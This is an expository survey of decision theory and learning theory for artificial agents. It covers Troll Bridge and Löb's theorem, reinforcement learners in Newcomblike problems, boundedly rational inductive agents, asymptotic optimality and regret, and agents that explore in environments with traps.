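The pattern that two players approach may depend on which traders were rich at the start. In the post's example, two inductors play chicken. In one, a rich trader makes swerving look bad on even-numbered days, and in the other, a rich trader does so on odd-numbered days. Each player learns to swerve on the days when the other goes straight. The pattern probably continues after both traders have lost their money, because a player that explores by going straight on a day when it usually swerves will crash. With the payoffs of the earlier chicken example, this pattern happens to be a good one, giving each player an average of 0.9.

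### Troll Bridge

Exploration can also give an agent a reason to avoid a safe action. *Troll Bridge*, a post that credits its results to Eisenstat, describes an agent that wants to cross a bridge. The agent gets 10 for crossing safely and 0 for not crossing. If it crosses "for a dumb reason", a troll blows up the bridge and the agent gets −10.

In the simplest version, the agent reasons in Peano arithmetic (PA), a standard set of axioms for the whole numbers. It looks for proofs of statements of the form "if I take this action, I get this payoff", and takes the action with the highest payoff it can prove. The troll blows up the bridge if the agent crosses and PA is inconsistent. The argument uses Löb's theorem, according to which PA can prove a statement X if it can prove "if X is provable, then X is true". Let X be "if the agent crosses, it gets −10". PA can reason as follows:

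1. Suppose that X is provable and that the agent crosses.
2. By its program, the agent crosses only if it has proved that crossing yields 10 or 0.
3. PA can also run the program and prove that the agent crosses. It therefore proves that the payoff is −10 and that it is some other number, so it is inconsistent.
4. The troll therefore blows up the bridge, and the agent gets −10.
5. So if X is provable, X is true.

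By Löb's theorem, PA proves X. The agent finds this proof and stays where it is.

An agent that acts only on proofs understandably refuses to cross, because it can't prove that its own logic is consistent. The post shows that an agent that uses probabilities also refuses, although one might expect it to weigh a small risk of inconsistency against a gain of 10. Such an agent can't calculate an expected payoff conditional on an action it is certain not to take, so it follows a "chicken rule" of taking any action to which it gives probability zero. The troll blows up the bridge only if this rule makes the agent cross. If the agent has proved that crossing yields −10, only the rule could make it cross, so the bridge would blow up. By Löb's theorem, the agent therefore has a proof that crossing yields −10, and it refuses. It would refuse even if it lost only a millionth of a unit in the explosion,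 because it is certain that crossing would cause one.

Exploration serves the same purpose for rarely taken actions as the chicken rule does for actions with probability zero, so the troll can also punish crossings that result from exploration. According to the post, a logical inductor agent that explores may cross for a long time and receive 10 each time. Eventually it finds the proof and stops crossing except when it explores. If its explorations have density zero, its average payoff tends to 0, however many times it crossed before. The post omits the proof for this case.

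An agent that learns from rewards alone, without logical reasoning, has a different problem, because whether it crosses depends on its initial expectations. If it starts out expecting a high payoff from crossing, it crosses and keeps crossing. If it expects a low one, it crosses only when it explores, and every such crossing ends in an explosion. The agent that reasons about itself stops crossing whatever it expected at first.

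One commenter thought the agent's reasoning was sane, since an agent that proves its own consistency must be inconsistent. The reply was that this is like judging a chess move by assuming that only a mad player would make it. The move might look mad only because the player avoids it, and the player might have no other reason to avoid it. The agent also reasons as if crossing could make arithmetic inconsistent. Dropping the chicken rule doesn't help, because the agent could then reject an action after proving that it won't take it, as in the choice between 5 and 10.

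*Policy Selection Solves Most Problems* argues that policy selection also fails here. The troll blows up the bridge whenever the agent picks its policy by exploring. Suppose the inductor has a proof by stage f(n) that crossing means an explosion, but the agent crosses anyway. If f(n) is large enough for the inductor to respect such proofs, the agent can't have expected more from crossing than from staying, so it must be exploring, and the bridge blows up. By Löb's theorem, it is therefore provable that crossing means an explosion. A slower-growing f lets the agent cross for longer, but if f(n) keeps growing, the early inductor eventually finds the proof and the agent stops crossing.

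Demski had not checked this argument in detail. One commenter doubted the step that uses Löb's theorem and asked what would happen if a trader with 90 percent of the initial wealth wanted the agent to cross. The reply was that if the inductor's probability jumps to 1 as soon as a statement has a proof, this trader loses everything when the proof that crossing is bad appears. The argument might fail if the inductor came to believe proven statements more slowly. If a limit on traders' bets kept the inductor from accepting the proof, the agent might keep crossing.

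### What learners from reward can converge to

Agents that learn only from rewards can't be misled by proofs, but they can still converge on bad behaviour if their environment predicts them. *Reinforcement Learning in Newcomblike Environments* (Bell, Linsefors and colleagues, 2021) studies problems in which the payoff depends on both the action and the agent's policy, which is the probability it gives to each action. The learners in the paper increasingly choose the action with the highest estimated value.

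As in the evil problem, such a learner can converge only to a ratifiable policy, whose actions are all optimal given that the learner follows it. This assumes that the learner's estimates become accurate whenever its policy converges. Common learning rules such as Q-learning satisfy this assumption if the learner tries every action infinitely often, its learning rates are suitable, and payoffs change continuously with the policy. Some examples show how ratifiable policies compare with the best one:

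| Problem | Best policy | Ratifiable policies |
|---|---|---|
| Newcomb's problem | One box: 10 | Two boxes: 5 |
| Death in Damascus | Each city half the time: 5 | Each city half the time: 5 |
| Coordination with a player who uses the same policy | Always *a*: 2 | Always *a*: 2; always *b*: 1; *a* a third of the time: 2/3 |

In this version of Newcomb's problem, if the agent takes one box with probability p, taking one box has an expected payoff of 10p and taking both has 10p + 5. Taking both always looks better by 5, so the learner can only converge to two-boxing. In the coordination game, both players receive 2 if they both choose *a*, 1 if they both choose *b*, and nothing otherwise. A learner that has settled on *b* gets nothing when it tries *a*, because the other player still chooses *b*, so it learns to keep choosing *b* even though both players would receive more if they both chose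 *a*.

A learner that stops exploring can avoid the loss in Newcomb's problem. The actions it keeps taking then only need to have the same value, which is trivially true if it keeps taking just one. Such a learner may keep taking one box and receive 10 every time. But in the choice between 5 and 10, it might keep taking the 5, so not exploring does not work in general.

Bell and colleagues proved that a ratifiable policy always exists if payoffs change continuously with the policy, but a learner may never reach it. In Death in Damascus, the only ratifiable policy is to choose each city with probability 1/2. A common type of learner takes the action that looks best, except when it explores, which it does less and less often. It never gives the two cities equal probability, so it can't converge to any policy. If it goes to one city with probability 1 − ε, its expected payoff is 20ε(1 − ε),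 which tends to 0 as ε does, while the best policy earns 5.

A softmax learner chooses each action with a probability proportional to e raised to the power of the action's estimated value divided by a "temperature", which falls over time. In an asymmetric version of Death in Damascus, the best policy goes to Aleppo with probability 2/3, and simulated softmax learners reliably found it when the temperature fell slowly enough. But Bell and colleagues constructed the Repellor Problem, where the only ratifiable policy is to choose each of three actions with probability 1/3. A softmax learner near this policy tends to move away from it, and almost surely never converges.

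Even if the policy doesn't converge, the share of the time the learner spends on each action may converge. For learners whose policies become nearly deterministic, every action whose share is positive in the limit must then have the same payoff when the learner takes it predictably. In Death in Damascus both cities meet this condition, because each yields 0 to a predictable traveller. So the learner may be doing badly even if the shares converge.

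Sometimes even the shares seem not to converge. Bell and colleagues simulated rock-paper-scissors against an opponent who uses the learner's own probabilities, with payoffs of 1 for a win, 0 for a draw and −10 for a loss. The learners moved between the three actions in longer and longer cycles. The researchers believe that the shares never settle in this game, but could not prove it. They also mention that a learner could in principle avoid these failures by estimating the value of whole policies instead of single actions. SADT similarly compares whole strategies.

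### Bounded inductive rationality

Oesterheld and colleagues propose a criterion that prevents an agent from dismissing an action it never tries. On each problem, the agent chooses an option and also states an estimate eₙ of its reward rₙ, where both lie between 0 and 1. A hypothesis h likewise recommends an option and promises a reward hₙ. The criterion has two conditions:

- **No overestimation.** On average in the limit, the agent's estimates are no higher than its rewards:
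  lim sup [(e₁ − r₁) + … + (eₙ − rₙ)] / n ≤ 0.
- **Coverage.** For each hypothesis h in a given class, either hₙ > eₙ on only finitely many problems, or the agent has tested h and its record tends to minus infinity along the problems on which hₙ > eₙ.

A test is a problem on which the agent chooses what h recommends. The record of h up to problem n is the sum of rₘ − hₘ over all tests m ≤ n. An agent that meets both conditions is a boundedly rational inductive agent (BRIA).

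In the choice between 5 and 10, one hypothesis is "take the 10, it will pay 1". An agent that takes the 5 and estimates 0.5 expects less than this hypothesis promises, so it has to test the hypothesis. Every test pays exactly 1, so the hypothesis's record stays at 0 and the agent may reject it only finitely often. After that, the agent's estimate must be 1. Since the agent may not overestimate, its average reward must then tend to 1, which is possible only if the problems on which it takes the 5 have density zero.

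The same argument gives a general theorem. Suppose that on each problem n the agent can quickly compute a number Lₙ and identify an option that pays at least Lₙ whenever the agent chooses it. Then in the limit the agent's average reward is at least the average of the Lₙ. Oesterheld and colleagues conclude that BRIAs learn to take one box in Newcomb's problem. This requires the predictor to foresee the agent's tests as well as its other choices. If it can't, the closed box may be empty during a test, so taking one box no longer guarantees a million.

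Promises prevent an unfair choice of tests from making a worse policy look better. Suppose an agent is repeatedly offered a set of numbers between 0 and 1 and receives the one it picks as its reward. One policy takes the largest number. Another takes the smallest number above 1/2 if there is one, and the largest otherwise. If the agent mostly tests the first policy when all the numbers are below 1/2, and the second when some are above it, the second policy has the higher average reward even though it is worse. With promises, the agent compares the reward from each hypothesis with what that hypothesis promised on that problem. A hypothesis that recommends the largest number and promises exactly that reward never falls short, no matter when the agent tests it.

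The theorem about guaranteed payoffs also has a version for lotteries that the agent merely cannot predict, such as bets on remote digits of pi. The paper calls a sequence of payoffs random with means μₙ if no sufficiently fast rule can select in advance an infinite subsequence on which the average payoff differs from the average of the means. If the means are quick to compute and the payoffs are random relative to the agent's computing limits, then the agent's average reward is at least the average of the μₙ in the limit.

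To prove this, the paper uses a hypothesis that recommends the lottery and promises slightly less than its mean, μₙ − ε. The agent selects its tests by a rule within its computing limits, so it can't systematically test the hypothesis on losing tickets. The hypothesis's record therefore rises by about ε per test, and the agent can reject it only finitely often. Since this holds for every ε above zero, the agent must eventually value the lottery at its mean or more.

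### An auction among hypotheses

The criterion would be of little use if no computable agent could meet it. Oesterheld and colleagues construct one by holding an auction among the hypotheses on every problem:

1. Each hypothesis bids the reward it promises, or all its wealth if it has less than that.
2. The agent follows the highest bidder's recommendation and uses the bid as its own estimate.
3. The winner pays its bid and receives the reward.
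4. Every hypothesis receives a small allowance, for example 1/(n·i²) for the ith hypothesis on problem n.

A hypothesis that promises too much loses money each time it wins the bidding, and soon can't bid high enough to win. But its allowances add up to infinity over time, so it can always bid high enough again later. If the agent keeps rejecting the hypothesis, the hypothesis must have lost more and more money in its tests, as coverage requires.

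The agent's total overestimation can't exceed the total allowance, because the hypotheses can't spend more than they receive. With the allowances above, the total allowance after a million problems is less than 24, so the average overestimation is less than 0.000024. To keep the agent computable, the designer gives allowances to only finitely many hypotheses at a time.

The agent needs slightly more computing time than the hypotheses it covers, and Oesterheld and colleagues show that this is unavoidable. If the agent were as fast as the hypotheses, one of them could compute the agent's choice, recommend a different option and promise a reward of 1. This hypothesis would promise more than the agent's estimate whenever that estimate was below 1, but the agent could never test it because it would never choose the recommended option. An agent therefore can't cover all hypotheses that are as fast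 as it is if it estimates less than 1 infinitely often on problems with at least two options.

### What two such agents can agree on

When two BRIAs play a game against each other, the criterion allows many outcomes. By the general theorem, each player averages at least its maximin payoff, the most it can guarantee with a fixed move. In the earlier game of chicken this is 0.8, because swerving guarantees that much, whereas AsDT averaged only 0.729. The paper's folk theorem shows that for any pattern of joint play that gives both players strictly more than their maximin payoffs, there are BRIAs whose moves have frequencies arbitrarily close to that pattern.

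Suppose that in the Prisoner's Dilemma mutual cooperation pays 2/3 and mutual defection 1/3, while a lone defector gets 1 and a lone cooperator 0. Two agents can cooperate almost always and estimate a payoff of 1/2 each time, because the criterion forbids only overestimates. The hypothesis "defect, it will pay 1" predicts a higher payoff, so each agent has to test it. In the paper's construction, each agent tests it when the other player also defects. Each test therefore pays 1/3, the hypothesis's record falls by 2/3, and the agents can go on cooperating.

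Oesterheld and colleagues consider this an advantage, because learners that minimise regret end up defecting. But the same construction can maintain a bad outcome. In the coordination game, with payoffs halved to fit between 0 and 1, each player's maximin payoff is 0. Two BRIAs may therefore choose *b* almost always and receive 1/2, although both would receive 1 if they chose *a*. Coverage requires the agent to test a hypothesis that promises more, but doesn't require the other player to respond favourably during the tests.

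### Averages without the best strategy

The criterion's condition on overestimation uses averages, so every guarantee about rewards does too. The record of a hypothesis is an ordinary sum, so an agent can test the hypothesis on a set of problems with density zero. The guarantees resemble the average standard, but they cover only rivals whose payoffs the agent can secure by choosing the same option or can expect from a lottery, so the criterion doesn't imply that the agent matches the best strategy.

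Oesterheld and colleagues did not want to require that an agent's average regret vanish. In the Simplified Adversarial Offer, an agent that takes the sure 1/2 has regret of 1/2 on every problem if we assume that the declined offer would have paid 1. An agent can make its average regret vanish if it can randomise independently of its environment, which artificial agents can almost always do in practice. Oesterheld and colleagues still object to a theory of choice that depends on randomisation, and they add that minimising regret can lower the reward the agent actually receives.

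Its example is a version of Newcomb's problem in which the agent takes action 1 with probability p. Action 1 pays 1/4 + p/2, and action 2 always pays p/4 more. The agent's expected reward is

1/4 + p/2 + p(1 − p)/4,

which rises from 1/4 at p = 0 to 3/4 at p = 1. Its regret compared with always taking action 2, with the prediction held fixed, is p²/4, which is lowest at p = 0. An agent that minimised regret would therefore give up two thirds of the highest reward. If both actions paid 1/4 + p/2, no agent would have any regret, although taking action 1 every time would still be best.

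The criterion also misses gains that require accepting a lower payoff on one problem to get a higher one on the next. In the choice between resting and harvesting again, with payoffs divided by 3, suppose each problem states what a harvest would now yield. The hypothesis "harvest, it will pay the stated amount" is always correct, so the agent's average reward must be at least the average stated amount. Each rest earns at least 1/3 less than the stated amount, so the agent's rests must have density zero. In the original units, a BRIA therefore averages 1, while alternating between resting and harvesting would average 1.5.

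## What a limit says about finite runs and irreversible mistakes

Suppose an AvDT agent acts at random on its first 10^100 problems and then starts to follow Demski's switching rule. His theorem still holds for this agent, because the proof depends only on what the agent does after its last switch. In counterfactual mugging on the digits of pi, deciding at random whether to pay earns about 2,475 dollars on average, so the AvDT agent's overall average would come within 1 percent of 4,950 dollars only after about 5 × 10^101 problems. The raw standard also does not depend on any finite number of problems, so no finite record of choices can show that an agent fails either standard.

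The same objection came up in the debate about induction. Hans Reichenbach recommended estimating the long-run frequency of an event by its frequency so far. He could not prove that a long-run frequency exists, but if it does, his rule eventually stays within any given margin of it. The same is true of infinitely many other rules, which estimate m/n + cₙ when m of the first n cases were positive, where the corrections cₙ tend to zero. One such rule gives 0.9 for the first 10^100 cases, whatever happens, and m/n after that. For any sample and any estimate, some rule of this kind gives that estimate.

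Reichenbach replied that we may use the simplest rule, since all the rules give the same estimate in the limit. Wesley Salmon objected that the rules give different estimates from finite samples, which are all anyone has. He tried to exclude the rivals with further conditions, such as requiring that an estimate not depend on the language used to describe the outcomes. Later work in formal learning theory compares rules by how many times their answer may have to change before it settles.

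A defender of AvDT can also appeal to simplicity, since "follow the best average so far" needs no special clause about the first 10^100 problems. A condition like Salmon's would count against AvDT, because its averages can change when the designer renumbers the problems. Counting changes of mind looks more promising, but Demski's proof limits the number of switches only after the averages are close to their limits, and it doesn't bound when that happens.

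### Rare problems with growing stakes

The average standard's tolerance of rare mistakes is reasonable if all problems matter about equally. Suppose instead that problem 2ᵏ has a stake of 4ᵏ for every k, while every other problem has a stake of 1. The agent receives the stake if it chooses correctly and 0 otherwise. An agent that errs only on the powers of two is right on about 99 percent of the first 1,024 problems, but collects only 1,013 out of a possible 1,399,114. Its share of the possible total approaches zero as the number of problems grows.

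If we count the stakes in full, this agent fails the average standard, because its average loss grows without bound. But the average payoff of the best strategy also grows without bound, so Demski's theorem doesn't apply, and an AvDT agent may do just as badly. Suppose the correct choice on the large problems alternates between left and right, and both choices pay 1 on all other problems. Each large stake outweighs all the earlier ones together, so the AvDT agent ends up making whichever choice was right on the previous large problem, and from then on it gets every large problem wrong.

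The designer could instead rescale each problem so that its payoffs lie between 0 and 1. The agent that errs on the powers of two then meets the average standard, because the rescaled payoffs no longer reflect how much those problems matter. The raw standard works better here because, even after rescaling, it rules out an agent that errs on infinitely many large problems. If the errors stop, the stakes eventually grow much larger than the early losses.

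### A mistake the agent cannot undo

So far, each mistake has affected only the problem on which the agent made it. Now suppose the payoff on every problem is 1 if the agent's first output was 1, and 0 otherwise. An AvDT agent has the strategies "always 1" and "always 0" on its list and happens to start with "always 0". After problem 1, it calculates that "always 1" would have averaged 1, and switches. From then on it outputs 1 but still receives 0 every time. Its estimate for "always 1" correctly stays at 1, because an agent that had followed this strategy from the start would have received 1 on every problem.

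As in the Big Match, Demski's theorem doesn't apply, because the sequence isn't tail-dependent. Demski acknowledged that his agent ignores such lasting effects when it chooses. The agent considers what it would have received if it had followed a strategy since problem 1, but it can only start following that strategy now.

With the counterfactuals Demski assumes, an agent could estimate before its first choice how each strategy would do over the next million problems. It would then output 1 straight away. But this requires good estimates on problem 1, when a logical inductor has hardly begun.

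Alternatively, the agent could compare at each point what it would receive by adopting each strategy from then on. After a wrong first output, every strategy yields 0, so whatever the agent does is optimal.

### Optimal from the agent's present position

Theorists of reinforcement learning judge agents in this second way. Lattimore and Hutter (2011), in *Asymptotically Optimal Agents*, consider an agent that repeatedly acts and receives an observation and a reward between 0 and 1. Each reward may depend on everything the agent has done before. The value of a policy at step t is a weighted average of the rewards from step t on, with weights that usually fall over time. Under geometric discounting, it is

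Vₜ = (1 − γ)(rₜ + γ·rₜ₊₁ + γ²·rₜ₊₂ + …),

where γ is a number between 0 and 1. If γ is 0.9, the next 22 rewards carry about 90 percent of the weight.

Let V*ₜ be the highest value any policy could achieve from the position the agent has reached. An agent is strongly asymptotically optimal if V*ₜ − Vₜ tends to zero in every environment of a given class. It is weakly asymptotically optimal if the running average of this gap tends to zero.

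Value counts future payoffs, mostly those in the near future, whereas AvDT's average gives equal weight to every problem since the first. V*ₜ is the best value achievable from the agent's current position, but AvDT compares the agent with rivals that start from problem 1. In the irreversible example, an agent that outputs 0 first has V*ₜ = 0 from step 2 on, so it counts as strongly optimal. Lattimore and Hutter point out that their definitions treat an agent as optimal even if its own policy led it into a "hell" state it can't leave.

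Discounting can also change which behaviour is best. In the choice between resting and harvesting, an agent that has just harvested gets a value of 3γ/(1 + γ) if it alternates and 1 if it harvests forever. Alternating is better only if γ is above 1/2. If γ is 0.4, an agent that always harvests is both strongly and weakly optimal, although it averages 1 and alternating would average 1.5.

Leike (2016) noted in *Nonparametric General Reinforcement Learning* a tension between discounting, which favours the present, and guarantees that concern only the limit. With γ at 0.9, rewards beyond the next hundred steps carry less than 1 part in 37,000 of the total weight, yet the agent may take far longer than that to start acting well. Some theorists therefore count rewards from the first step and let γ tend to 1. By that measure, an agent whose first output is wrong in the irreversible example loses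 everything, however close γ is to 1.

### Which agents can be optimal

Lattimore and Hutter proved that if the discounting is computable, no deterministic agent is strongly optimal in every deterministic computable environment. In one such environment, "up" always pays 1/2 and "down" pays 0. A strongly optimal agent must eventually stop playing long stretches of "down", because each one lowers its value. In another computable environment, the rewards are the same until the agent plays "down" for long enough, after which "down" pays 1 forever. The agent never plays "down" long enough to discover this, so its value stays at least 1/4 below the best.

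They also proved that a deterministic computable agent can't even be weakly optimal. A computable environment can run the agent's program and reward only the action the agent doesn't take, much as Omega does in the evil problem.

For some kinds of discounting, no deterministic agent is weakly optimal, even an incomputable one. For example, if the reward at step k has weight 1/(k(k + 1)), half of the weight remaining at step t always lies from step 2t onward. The agent may therefore have to try an action from step t to step 2t to find out whether it leads to more reward. These trials take up so much of its history that the average gap can't tend to zero.

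Under geometric discounting, Lattimore and Hutter found a weakly optimal agent. It acts on the first environment that fits its history in a list of all deterministic computable environments. At each step k, it starts exploring with probability 1/k, which means acting at random for about log k steps. These bursts eventually outlast any fixed horizon, yet the agent explores on only about a hundred of its first million steps. No program can implement this agent, because finding the first environment that fits is not computable.

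Randomising agents can be strongly optimal. In *A Strongly Asymptotically Optimal Agent in General Environments*, Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2019) constructed one called Inq, which is strongly optimal with probability 1 in every computable environment, including random ones. They assume a bounded horizon, which geometric discounting provides. Inq assigns a probability to each environment. For each number m, it finds the m-step plan that it expects to change these probabilities most. The more it expects to learn from a plan, the more likely it is to take that plan's next step. Otherwise it takes the action with the highest expected value. Since there is only a finite amount to learn, its probability of exploring tends to zero.

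An agent can explore infinitely often and still be strongly optimal, because its value is an expectation over its own random choices. Suppose an agent explores at step t with probability 1/t. At step 10,000, its chance of exploring in the next 22 steps is about 0.2 percent, so it expects to lose very little. When it does explore, its actual reward may still drop to 0. Strong optimality therefore resembles the raw standard applied to expected payoffs, and a strongly optimal agent can still fail the raw standard on the payoffs it receives.

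### When an agent can recover

Leike connects these standards with regret, meaning here the expected reward an agent loses over the first *m* steps compared with following the best policy from the start. No agent can keep its regret sublinear in every environment. Suppose in one environment the first action *a* leads to a reward of 1 forever and *b* to 0 forever, and in another the rewards are swapped. Even an agent that chooses at random has a regret of at least *m*/2 in one of the two.

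Leike proved that regret is sublinear if the agent is asymptotically optimal in mean and the environment is recoverable. Asymptotic optimality in mean requires the expected gap between V*ₜ and Vₜ to tend to zero. Leike showed that Thompson sampling achieves this in any countable class of environments. A Thompson sampling agent draws an environment at random according to its current beliefs, acts optimally for it for a while, and then draws again.

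To define recoverability, Leike compares an agent that has followed the optimal policy up to step t with one that has followed any other policy. Both act optimally from step t on. The environment is recoverable if the largest possible difference between their expected values at step t tends to zero as t grows.

The theorem also requires that every step have positive weight, that the weights never increase, and that the horizon grow more slowly than t. Otherwise an agent could lose heavily on steps that carry little weight, or spend a fixed share of its time exploring.

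Recoverability can fail even when the damage is easy to repair. In the harvest example, the best value is 3/(1 + γ) for an agent that has just rested and 3γ/(1 + γ) for one that has just harvested. If γ is fixed at 0.9, the difference stays at about 0.16, so the environment isn't recoverable, although it is tail-dependent. The difference disappears only if the agent becomes more far-sighted over time, with γ approaching 1. Without the theorem's assumption, an agent can act optimally by its own discounting while its regret keeps growing. For the agent with γ = 0.4, regret grows by 0.5 per step.

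The converse of Leike's theorem is false. Suppose an agent chooses between an option that always pays 1 and one that always pays 0, and takes the second only on steps 1, 2, 4, 8 and so on. Its regret grows only logarithmically with the number of steps. But on each of those steps its value is at least 1 − γ below the optimal value, so it isn't asymptotically optimal in mean.

### Exploration that destroys the agent

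In environments with traps, the exploration needed for optimality is dangerous. Cohen, Catt and Hutter (2020), in *Curiosity Killed or Incapacitated the Cat and the Asymptotically Optimal Agent*, assume that no course of action in the true environment brings the agent's value close to the maximum of 1. They prove that, for any event, a strongly optimal agent will with probability 1 either cause the event or become unable to cause it. If the event is the agent's destruction, the agent either destroys itself or becomes unable to, which they call incapacitation.

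The proof first shows that such an agent must try every course of action infinitely often. Suppose it tried one only finitely often in a situation that keeps recurring. Then there is a computable environment that matches the agent's experience so far, but in which one more try would bring a reward of 1 forever. The agent would never make that try, so it would not be optimal there.

Now suppose some course of action has at least a 1/1000 chance of destroying the agent each time the agent tries it in this situation. The agent's chance of surviving ten thousand tries is below 1 in 20,000, and its chance of surviving infinitely many is zero. A similar theorem holds for weakly optimal agents if the dangerous situation recurs on a positive fraction of steps.

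This theorem does not specify when the agent will be destroyed. Suppose an agent explores at step n with probability 1/n, and each exploration has a 1/1000 chance of destroying it. The agent has a 98.6 percent chance of surviving the first million steps, and its chance of survival falls to 37 percent only around step 10^434. But an agent that explores so little would not be optimal in every computable environment, because it could miss opportunities that arise very rarely.

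An agent that maximises its expected value may stop exploring. In an example from the 2020 paper, a safe action always pays 1/2. With probability 1/2, a risky action always pays 0, and otherwise it starts to pay 1 from some unknown step. With γ at 0.9, trying the risky action once at the start and keeping to it if it pays has an expected value of 0.5875, so exploring is worthwhile. If the agent tries again at step 100 and receives 0, any later try has an expected value of at most about 0.455, so the agent keeps to the safe action. If the risky action starts to pay at step 10,000, the agent will never find out. Cohen and colleagues consider this reasonable, given the danger of exploring, although the agent isn't asymptotically optimal.

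One proposed agent, called Mentee, lets a mentor choose its exploratory actions. It asks the mentor less and less often, and in the limit it does at least as well as the mentor. This guarantee is weaker than asymptotic optimality because it compares the agent with the mentor instead of the best possible policy. The mentor need not be an expert, but the designer has to trust it not to do anything disastrous.

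### Environments that contain other learners

Lattimore and Hutter worried that an agent whose environment contains another learning agent could face an endless race to be the more complex of the two. A Bayesian agent learns to predict its opponents if its prior gives some probability to their actual strategies, a condition game theorists call a grain of truth. This condition is hard to meet when the opponents also reason about the agent, because the best response to a class of strategies may lie outside that class.

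Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2024), in *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, solve this problem with a reflective oracle. The oracle answers questions about programs that may consult it, and can answer at random when a definite answer would cause a contradiction. The resulting class of strategies contains all computable strategies and the best responses of Bayesian players to the class. In any unknown computable game, players from this class that use Thompson sampling converge to an ε-Nash equilibrium, in which no player can expect to gain more than ε by changing its strategy alone.

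These strategies are limit-computable, meaning a program can produce approximations that converge to them. Nobody can tell in general how close the current approximation is, so there is no bound on the time needed to compute the strategies or reach equilibrium. The equilibrium may also be a poor one, such as both players always choosing *b* in the earlier coordination game.

### Bounding mistakes instead of time

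One critic argued that the definition of a logical inductor is too weak to be useful in practice, because it allows a trader to keep profiting for a very long time. The usual construction also adds traders one at a time, in an arbitrary order. If it stopped adding them after some astronomically large number, the general theorems would no longer hold, but the output would not change within anyone's lifetime.

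The critic compared this to finding a root of a continuous function by testing all the fractions in an arbitrary order. The search eventually gets as close to the root as one likes, but nobody would choose it over Newton's method, which uses the function's slope to decide where to look next.

A defender of this approach replied that no forecaster can have a uniform time bound. If two hypotheses make the same predictions for the first 10^100 days, nobody can tell them apart sooner, and the same is true of ordinary Bayesian inference. But one can bound how much a trader gains in total, and so how many mistakes of a given size the forecaster makes. In the defender's construction, each trader has a starting weight w, and the forecaster considers versions of the trader with different limits on their losses. If the average limit is c, and a share q of the limits, by weight, lies above b, then a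 trader whose possible losses never reach b can gain at most

c / (w·q).

For instance, suppose the limits 1, 2, 3 and so on have weights 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on, so the average limit is 2. A trader with a starting weight of 1/1000 that never risks a loss of 1 can then gain at most 4,000. If it gains at least 0.1 from each mistake of a given kind, the forecaster makes at most 40,000 such mistakes, but they may come at any time.

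The bound is useful only if the right traders start with substantial weights. The defender suggested giving more weight to traders with shorter programs, assuming that simple patterns matter most. The critic agreed that such an ordering would be interesting, but thought that the ordering, rather than the definition of a logical inductor, would determine how well the method worked in practice. Neither had a theorem about any particular ordering.

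Much better bounds exist for an easier problem. Suppose an agent learns after each problem what all k of its strategies would have earned, its choices don't affect later problems, and nobody can predict its random draws. Hedge, a standard online learning algorithm, shifts probability towards the strategies that would have earned more. If payoffs lie between 0 and 1 and the designer knows n in advance, its expected regret over n problems is at most √(n·ln k / 2). With two strategies and 10,000 problems, this bound is about 59, or 0.006 per problem. AvDT also assumes that the agent can compute what its strategies would have earned, so on problems of this kind a designer could replace Demski's guarantee about the limit with one about finite runs.

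A bound on the number of mistakes is most useful when each mistake reduces the agent's payoff by about the same amount. In the irreversible example, a single mistake eliminates every later payoff. When stakes grow, the total loss from 40,000 mistakes depends on which problems the agent gets wrong.
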